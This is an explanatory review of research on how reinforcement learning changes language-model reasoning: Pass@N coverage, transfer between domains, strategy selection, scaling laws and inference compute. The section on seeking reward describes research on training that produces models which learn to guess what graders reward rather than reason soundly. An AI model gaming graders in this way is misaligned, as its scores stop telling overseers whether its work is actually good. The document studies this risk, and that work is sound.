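Most of the gain in Pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, during which Pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised Pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered Pass@256 by 4.4. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms, each tested at a single point in training, gave similar results to GRPO.

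The problems each model solved also overlapped heavily. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

Yue and colleagues then measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. The solutions had low perplexity, which they take as evidence that the base model could already produce them. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because they used only two problems and perplexity averages over every token. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity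 by less than 1%, even though the base model would almost never write it.

Their explanation is that a model can learn only from its own attempts, and its pretraining determines which attempts it is likely to make. Learning from another model's solutions avoids this restriction. For example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

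Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer, even by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model may well reach some correct answers through bad reasoning.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, a measure they call CoT-Pass@K. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each chain of thought several times, and checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand.

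Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Under ordinary Pass@N, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was small on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. They attribute the Minerva result to its physics problems and free-form answers, which the training had not covered.

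Their theory explains how rewarding answers alone can favour sound reasoning. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −*p*(α − β)/σ

If *p* is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, these come to about +0.97 and −0.24, so training favours sound reasoning on average. But a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is sound or faulty, and in this example 57% of the rewarded attempts contain faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated the training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its solutions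 were flawed.

Neither the theory nor the new measure shows that training creates reasoning. If *p* is zero, training has no sound reasoning to reward. The measure also depends on a judge model trained on a reasoning model's solutions, and the judge may rate solutions in the same style more favorably.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. In five of the six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one valid chain. Both groups can be right, because a base model may write many bad solutions and occasionally a good one. Code is a better test because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from another model, AceReason-Nemotron,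 which kept its lead over its starting model on a newer set of coding problems.

### Problems the base model never solved

Most of the runs that Yue and colleagues studied were short and covered one domain. In ProRL (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer and reported that it could solve problems its base model could not. The clearest gains came on tasks where the base model had done badly, such as puzzles about two-dimensional shapes made of letters. They suspected that earlier experiments had ended before the models had explored enough to find anything new. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL also reports that Pass@N fell in some cases.

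When a model trains for a long time on many kinds of problems, it is hard to tell which problems taught it which skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaner test based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The researchers created new families of puzzles and a small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours.

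A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every puzzle in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO did not help because the model had no successes to learn from. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This moved the model closer to a solution, but progress soon stalled with almost no program passing every test. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

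This is the best evidence in the dispute that reinforcement learning can teach a skill the base model lacks for practical purposes, but it doesn't show that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero. At the study's usual settings, 450 steps involve about 346,000 attempts. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts would probably be missing from a sample of 128 but would turn up about 35 times in 346,000.

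On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on a related family could replace partial credit when both families involved matching colour patterns, but not when the practice puzzles treated the colours as binary numbers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, so that some attempts succeeded. Pass@256 then improved more consistently than under ordinary training, but the new ideas came partly from the teacher.

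### New combinations of old skills

A model might also gain abilities by combining skills it already has. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and it practised features such as gravity and moving containers separately. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. It still failed nearly every problem that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a ball's path would repeat exactly. They suggest that code is unusually easy to combine, since a programmer can often join two working modules without inventing a new method.

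*Composition-RL* (2026) chained mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after training on single problems. This may reflect greater reliability on each problem more than a new skill. If success on each problem is independent, a rise in accuracy per problem from about 74% to 88% would produce the same gain.

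Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguished a model's ability to combine steps in new ways from its ability to solve longer problems. They used Countdown, a game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each solution has a structure, defined by the order of its calculations and how their results are joined. After reinforcement learning, the model succeeded with structures it had not seen in training, though it learned evenly balanced ones first and remained weak on some lopsided ones.

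Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning. Their problems use arithmetic on 11 numbers written as arbitrary symbols. Some ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on forward solutions, backward solutions or both, using problems of two to five steps. The table shows accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

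| Training | Forward only | Backward only | Both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning on short problems | 48.0% | 18.4% | 60.0% |
| Or reinforcement learning on long problems | 58.3% | 50.8% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 steps to match each problem with the right one, and then got better at carrying them out. The forward-only model never learned to work backwards. It finished at 11% on problems with an unknown starting number, where guessing would score 9%. Lucky guesses would have earned it some rewards on these problems, but these did not lead it to a better method.

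Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a similar result for chained problems. When fine-tuning had included chains of two parts, reinforcement learning helped the model solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, it didn't help, even though the model could solve the parts separately. They note that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills.

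Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a skill. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model chooses each one correctly half the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of each correct step to 90%, the model will succeed in about 12% of attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model regularly produce solutions that the base model would be unlikely to find in any realistic number of attempts, even if it teaches no new steps.

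### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, try to explain both transfer and the crossing curves by selection. (This is Ziheng Cheng, not Zhoujun Cheng, whose group compared six training domains.) They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 solutions from the model before training with 16 from the model after training. A language model sorted the solutions by strategy, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic. Searching every case and simplifying an equation, for example, count as different strategies.

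The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three strategies, and the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 solutions.

But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. On another coding question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16 solutions. This does not show that training created new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Comparing a second set of 16 base model solutions with the first would show how many strategies look new by chance.

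Cheng and colleagues describe an answer as the outcome of two choices. For a problem *x*, the model first picks a strategy *z* and then uses it to produce an answer *y*:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first factor on the right is selection and the second is execution. Training on one problem can change which strategy the model picks for another, to the extent that the model represents the two problems similarly.

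Their transfer theorem describes where this leads after long training. Each strategy gets a score for a target problem, which adds up the similarity between the target and every training problem the strategy can solve. Only the strategies with the highest score survive, and they keep their relative frequencies from the base model. If π₀ is the base model's probability of picking a strategy, the probability of picking one that works on the target becomes

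π₀(strategies that survive and work) / π₀(strategies that survive)

Suppose the base model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B equally and eliminates C. A and B have a combined probability of 0.8, so A rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B rises to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. On a target that needs B, the chance of picking the right strategy rises from 0.3 to 0.375. On a target that needs C, it falls from 0.2 to zero, which is forgetting. On a target where either B or C works, it falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

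The result is all or nothing only in the limit. Suppose training has so far cut C from 0.2 to 0.04 on a single training problem, and the target's similarity to that problem is 0.5, where 1 means the full change carries over. C on the target then falls only to about 0.09.

The limit also depends on A and B being exactly tied, because B would eventually disappear as well if training favoured A even slightly. The theorem assumes that the list of strategies and the representation of each problem are fixed, and that the training problems do not overlap in that representation. Real models meet none of these assumptions exactly, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the direction of a change than for predicting its size.

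The theory also fits the finding that models forget more after SFT than after reinforcement learning, because SFT trains the model only on the strategies the teacher demonstrated, even if others also work.

### Opposite results from the same training

Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on several other benchmarks they moved in opposite directions:

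| Benchmark | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |

The theory allows models with different initial preferences to gain and lose on different tasks. A simpler explanation for some of the difference between Gemma and Qwen is that Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning to present its answers properly. Some losses also seem unrelated to reasoning strategy. In one ToolUse example, the trained Qwen failed the question because, after making the correct call, it made up the tool's reply and kept making calls.

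Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once, also moved both ways:

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

The AIME changes are too small to interpret. Each is a difference of two problems out of 30, and three of the four problems were solved only one to three times in 1,024 attempts. The gains are larger on BoxNet, a set of puzzles about moving coloured boxes to their targets. Gemma failed one of these puzzles in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it in 749 afterwards. Training can also remove a skill. Qwen solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts before training on mathematics and code together, and in none afterwards, because every program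 it wrote after training was too slow.

Reinforcement learning can widen coverage by selecting existing strategies, without adding new ones. If training raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%. Coverage falls if training suppresses the only strategy that works. Selection would therefore reconcile ProRL's results with those of Yue and colleagues, since coverage should grow mainly on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds and shrink on tasks where it already finds most solutions with enough attempts.

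### Broad transfer and the limit set by pretraining

If reinforcement learning only selects existing skills, it could still improve reasoning in many domains. Pretraining exposes a model to legal arguments, diagnoses and proofs, but the model may not use the best methods it has seen. Suppose it answers legal questions from first impressions 70% of the time, works through each condition 20% of the time, and works through each condition and checks for exceptions the remaining 10%. If training on mathematics eliminates answers from first impressions, keeps the other two methods in the same proportion, and has the same effect in law, the model will check for exceptions a third of the time. On legal questions that require this check, it will choose the right method more than three times as often, without any reinforcement learning on law.

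Selection would then look like the general reasoning skill that Tamay Besiroglu described when the same habits are useful in both domains, but it would hurt performance when they are not. For example, a habit of exhaustive checking might help with a contract but hurt in a task that calls for a quick, well-formatted reply.

However, this gain is limited. If the model gets those legal questions right 60% of the time when it checks for exceptions, its accuracy rises from 6% to 20%, but could not exceed 60% even if it always checked. To improve further, it would have to carry out the method better, which may require more legal knowledge. This could be one reason training small models on mathematics helped so little in law, finance and medicine in the transfer experiments.

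On this account, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, because the base model must already have the right strategy and be able to carry it out in the new domain. Developers can improve both by training the model on different text before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model went from 47% to 96% because fine-tuning had given it two strategies to choose from. The synthetic reasoning text now used in mid-training may have a similar effect on a much larger scale.

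Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria result suggests that a model can get past the limit in the domain it trains on if partial credit can guide it to a first success. They expect the same approach to work in mathematics and science wherever someone can score intermediate progress. The model would still need training in each domain, and nobody has shown that a skill acquired this way carries over to a distant one.

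## Whether transfer grows with training compute and variety

Developers can scale reinforcement learning by using more compute on the tasks a model already trains on, or by adding new kinds of task. Researchers have measured the effect of extra compute fairly well, though mostly on problems like those used in training. There is less evidence on the effect of adding new kinds of task, although some of the boldest forecasts, such as Mechanize's prediction of a "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning, depend on that effect.

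### How large the reinforcement learning stage has become

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. It also cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

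Growth at that pace can't last long. If reinforcement learning starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute, a 27-fold increase would bring the two level, and any further growth would require more total compute. Epoch AI made a similar argument in *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025). It expected that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

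Some developers have since described their training in steps instead of compute. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to keep improving over "many thousands of steps", and Meta plots the progress of its Muse Spark model against steps too. But the compute needed for a step depends on the size of the model and the number and length of its attempts. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek used about as many for 10,400 steps with a far larger one. We therefore can't tell from step counts alone how much the reinforcement learning stage has grown since 2025.

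### A law with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues propose a formula for how a model's pass rate grows with training compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate before training. A is the ceiling on the pass rate with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

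Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and is halfway between them after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. After 30,000 GPU-hours, the model has made 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%, of the possible gain, so its pass rate is 50%. The table compares this curve with a log-linear law, under which each tripling of compute adds the same number of points.

| GPU-hours | Log-sigmoid law | Log-linear law |
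|---|---|---|
| 3,333 | 30% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 90,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 270,000 | 59% | 70% |

A researcher who stopped at 30,000 GPU-hours could not tell which law described the model's performance. The log-linear law predicts improvement without limit, so it must eventually fail for any score that cannot exceed 100%, but it may work well over the range of compute a developer can afford.

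To test their law, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Similar extrapolations were accurate for a larger model and for training on mathematics and code together, where each domain followed its own curve.

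A model's ceiling can change with how it is trained. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer responses slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A plateau may therefore reflect the training method, the response limit or the model's size rather than the most that reinforcement learning can achieve.

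These curves describe performance on new problems of the kind the model practised, so they don't show how training on mathematics affects performance in law. Khatri and colleagues found that when each update used a small batch of problems, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. Larger batches avoided this. But their main outside benchmark was the AIME, which is also mathematics.

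### Growth with no visible ceiling

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth in both Pass@1 and Pass@16 on the training data. Meta takes this as a sign that training made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse. Yue and colleagues had found lower coverage after training, but they tested on new problems. A model can improve on its training problems partly by learning the answers.

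Muse Spark's accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks it had not seen in training, and Meta concludes that the gains "predictably generalize". But Meta does not identify those tasks in its announcement. New mathematics problems would count as unseen tasks for a model trained on mathematics, so the result could reflect anything from in-domain learning to broad transfer.

### Forecasting other domains

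Cheng and colleagues, who modelled transfer as a change in which strategies a model picks, tested both laws outside the training domain. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted the curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point total compute had nearly doubled.

Both laws forecast the mathematics scores well, but their forecasts for coding and planning were much less reliable because those scores fluctuated more during training. Neither law was consistently more accurate. Scores for the mathematics-only copy stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while those for the copy trained on both domains levelled off on several benchmarks, as the log-sigmoid law predicts.

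The slopes of the fitted log-linear curves also roughly measure how fast transfer grows. The last column below gives these slopes for the mathematics-only copy, in percentage points gained per doubling of training steps.

| Benchmark | Before training | Step 200 | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% | 87.4% | 2.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3% | 33.1% | 5.4 |
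| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 14.0% | 25.2% | 3.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 4.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 1.1 |

More mathematics training kept improving programming, but slowly. At 1.1 points per doubling, another 10 points on LiveCodeBench would take roughly 450 times as much training, if the trend continued. Planning improved almost as fast as mathematics, but part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, which had a large effect on ACPBench scores in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. Mathematics improved faster than programming, which is consistent with the widening gap reported in *Breaking Barriers*.

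The coding results are a poor basis for estimating a ceiling. For the copy trained on mathematics and code, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench is 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in steps. The model had reached 36.7% by step 200, so the first estimate implies a further gain of about 12 points and the second a gain of about one. On the 2024 AIME, the two methods give ceilings within a point of each other.

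Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws from their theory of strategy selection, as approximations that hold over a limited range of training. A good fit over a short training run is therefore weak evidence that either law holds over a longer one.

The same theory suggests that transfer can lag behind progress in the training domain. If the same strategies solve two problems with similarity *c*, training that multiplies the odds of picking a working strategy on the practised problem by *k* multiplies the odds on the other by *k^c*. For example, a model might start with a 20% chance on both problems, with *c* equal to 0.5. If training raises its chance on the practised problem to 80%, its odds on that problem rise by a factor of 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. Its odds on the other problem rise by a factor of 4, which takes its chance to 50%. If more training multiplies the practised odds by 16 again,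 the model's chance on the practised problem rises only from 80% to 98.5%, but its chance on the other rises from 50% to 80%.

If this is right, a developer who stops when scores in the training domain flatten could miss much of the transfer. But training past that point could take far more compute than reaching it, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed. Forgetting can also keep growing after those scores flatten.

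### How pretraining sets the return

Comparing more pretraining with more reinforcement learning is expensive, and outsiders rarely know what data a language model was pretrained on. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained four of the model sizes with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only when every move in its solution was correct.

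The researchers measured each model's pretraining loss, which is lower when the model better predicts the moves in human games it has not seen. Models with lower loss did better on puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if loss ordered the models perfectly by puzzle score, was 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 at the highest. Pretraining loss predicted models' scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than their scores before it.

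Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues combine the two findings in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the reinforcement learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. *f* gives the score at C_ref, and *g* gives the points added by each tenfold increase in C. Suppose one model scores 40% at C_ref and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while a model with more pretraining scores 50% and gains 6. After a hundredfold increase, they score 48% and 62%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 14.

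The formula still implies that developers should spend part of the total budget on reinforcement learning. The best share rises with the budget, from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. Both figures are far above R1-Zero's 3.75%, but a ratio from small chess models may not apply to a large language model.

On hard puzzles, extra reinforcement learning raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but in other positions it made the model more confident in a wrong move. Pass@16 barely improved in the larger models, and additional pretraining often raised it more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning.

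Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. They saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster.

Both experiments used pretraining data from the domain they tested, so they did not measure transfer. But they suggest why more reinforcement learning on mathematics might improve some domains much faster than others. If the pattern holds within each domain, a model that learned little about contract law in pretraining will perform worse there at first and improve more slowly, even when its reasoning habits carry over.

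### From one domain to two

The two runs by Cheng and colleagues are also a small test of variety. Both used 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts per run. The data differed only in that one run added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | Mathematics only | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
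| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3% | 33.1% | 46.2% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 11.4% | 17.7% | 25.1% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 30.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1% | 37.0% | 36.7% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 20.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 56.7% |

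Adding code to the training improved programming, and scores in mathematics, planning and science also rose. Scores on healthcare exams barely changed, and the losses in tool use and instruction following grew slightly. Training on a second domain therefore seems to have increased both the gains and the losses from the first, without extending the gains to a field as distant as healthcare.

Some of these differences may be chance, because there was only one run of each kind. The 13-point difference on the AIME is surprisingly large for a change to less than a tenth of the problems. The reward also differed, since coding attempts earned partial credit for each test they passed, while mathematics answers were scored only as right or wrong. In the earlier SynLogic experiment, adding logic puzzles to a mixture of mathematics and code raised scores in those subjects by only about a point.

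### Combining environments

Developers can also create variety by combining existing environments. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes RACES, a method that joins simple environments into longer tasks. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the combined tasks and another on the individual environments.

The copy trained on individual environments earned higher rewards throughout training than the copy trained on combined tasks, and its rewards rose faster. But most of that improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks, where the combined-task copy kept improving for longer. The researchers conclude that the combined-task copy learned more general patterns of reasoning, while the other copy adapted too closely to its training environments.

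Rapid progress in training is thus a poor guide to how well a model will generalise, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. The combined tasks were also longer and harder, and training on harder tasks might improve performance elsewhere even if they all came from one domain. *Composition-RL* had already improved results by chaining mathematics problems together, without adding a new domain.

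To isolate the effect of variety, researchers could give copies of one model the same training compute, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 environments of similar difficulty, and test them all on environments withheld from training. They would also have to account for how closely the withheld environments resemble the training ones, because a close match is more likely among 1,000 environments than among 10. A model might do better on a withheld spreadsheet task because it had practised on a similar one, not because it reasons better in general. If variety teaches general skills, scores should also rise on withheld environments that have no close match in training.

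### Why variety might favour general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A trait is any recurring feature of a model's behaviour, such as checking its work or trying to guess what the grader will reward. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a simplified mathematical model, proposes that more varied training favours one general strategy, thinking about how to obtain reward. A commenter on the post extends the idea to any generally useful way of thinking, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to others.

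Suppose a developer splits 10,000 training attempts evenly among environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets up to 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. A general strategy gets the same practice there, plus whatever carries over from the other nine. If a tenth carries over, the total is 1,000 + 0.1 × 9,000, or 1,900. With 1,000 environments, the trick gets up to 10 attempts' worth, while the general strategy gets 10 + 0.1 × 9,990, or about 1,009. The general strategy therefore gets about twice as much practice as the trick with 10 environments, and about 100 times as much with 1,000.

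However, its total practice in any one environment falls from 1,900 to 1,009. When transfer is incomplete, more variety can make a model rely more on general strategies but leave it less skilled at them. Developers may therefore need to increase compute along with the number of environments.

### Seeking reward as a general strategy

Careful reasoning helps in many environments, but so does working out how the grader awards points. *Physics of RL* examines when training produces a "reward-seeker", a model that habitually thinks about how to get reward and acts accordingly. In the post's simplified account, each attempt either involves such thinking or relies on skills specific to the environment. Both approaches improve with practice and can carry over to similar environments.

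In simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the number of environments grew. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant, and this relationship was roughly linear on log-log axes. For example, if making reward-seeking ten times rarer tripled the number of environments needed, making it a hundred times rarer would multiply that number by about nine.

These results depend on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives the AI an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. The theoretical model leaves out ways the two approaches might help each other. One commenter objected that it should include a penalty for thinking about the grader, since doing so is not worthwhile if the AI still has to learn every task separately. The post warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes testing them in small language models.

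Another commenter noted that arithmetic also generalises well without being reward-seeking, and a reply added that the same is probably true of most abstract reasoning skills. The theory therefore gives some support to the hope that thousands of environments will produce general reasoning. But it also means that a model may succeed in a new environment because it is good at guessing what graders reward, which would help in any environment that has a grader, rather than because it reasons well.

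If a model trained this way writes a legal brief that earns full marks under new grading criteria, it may have reasoned well about the law, or it may have recognised what such criteria usually reward, such as many citations and a section on counterarguments. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving it cases where the strongest argument is short and breaks the usual pattern, then asking lawyers whether the model's argument is sound. A model that had learned to reason about law should write the short argument, even if that argument would have scored lower under the criteria used in training.

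## Where extra inference compute helps

Developers and users can also let a trained model use more compute on each answer. The extra thinking helps a lot in mathematics but little in factual recall and creative writing, and it lowers accuracy on some tasks. Reasoning training teaches models to use longer chains of thought, so the range of domains where longer chains help is some evidence of how general that training is.

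### Longer chains and repeated attempts

A model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of thought, but it has to learn to do this. In tests on medical questions, *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* found that models without reasoning training typically used only 500 to 1,000 tokens, even when they were allowed more.

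The alternative is to attempt the problem many times and submit one of the answers, which requires a way to choose among them. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and scattered other answers in the rest. A perfect checker would find a right answer among ten attempts 97% of the time, because the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, gets worse with more attempts in this case. The right answer wins the vote about 10% of the time with 100 attempts and almost never with 1,000.

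Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split the success rate into two factors:

success rate = P(at least one attempt is correct) × P(the submitted attempt is correct, if at least one is)

When a model makes N attempts at a problem, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is the chance that at least one attempt is correct (Pass@N) multiplied by the chance of then selecting a correct one, which depends on the verifier. A programmer can run tests on each attempt, but a lawyer has no equivalent way to check ten draft briefs.

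*Interaction Scaling* (2026) points out that longer reasoning chains and repeated attempts use only the information in the model's weights and the prompt. Feedback from an outside tool, such as a program that runs the model's code, adds information the model did not have.

### How accuracy grows with tokens

Over the middle of its range, a reasoning model's accuracy on a benchmark often follows a simple rule:

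accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimates that a hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly raises a model's score from about 20% to 80% on benchmarks such as the AIME. That is about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase, or 9 per doubling. Using OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, Ord estimates that the same gain requires increasing reinforcement learning compute about 10,000-fold. On other benchmarks, accuracy may level off below 80% or rise at a different, often slower, rate.

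Under this rule, each doubling of tokens adds the same gain, so each additional token adds less. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 family scored 37.8% on AIME problems with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The two doublings added 8.7 and 7.3 percentage points, close to Ord's estimate, while the gain per token fell by more than half.

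The gain from extra inference compute also depends on how good the model already is. With ten attempts and a perfect checker, a 10% success rate rises to 65%, but a 90% rate can rise by only 10 points and a 0.01% rate rises to just 0.1%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that inference compute in general helps most when a model is competent but still has room to improve. A flat curve in law could therefore mean that the questions were too easy or too hard for the model, even if reasoning matters a lot in law.

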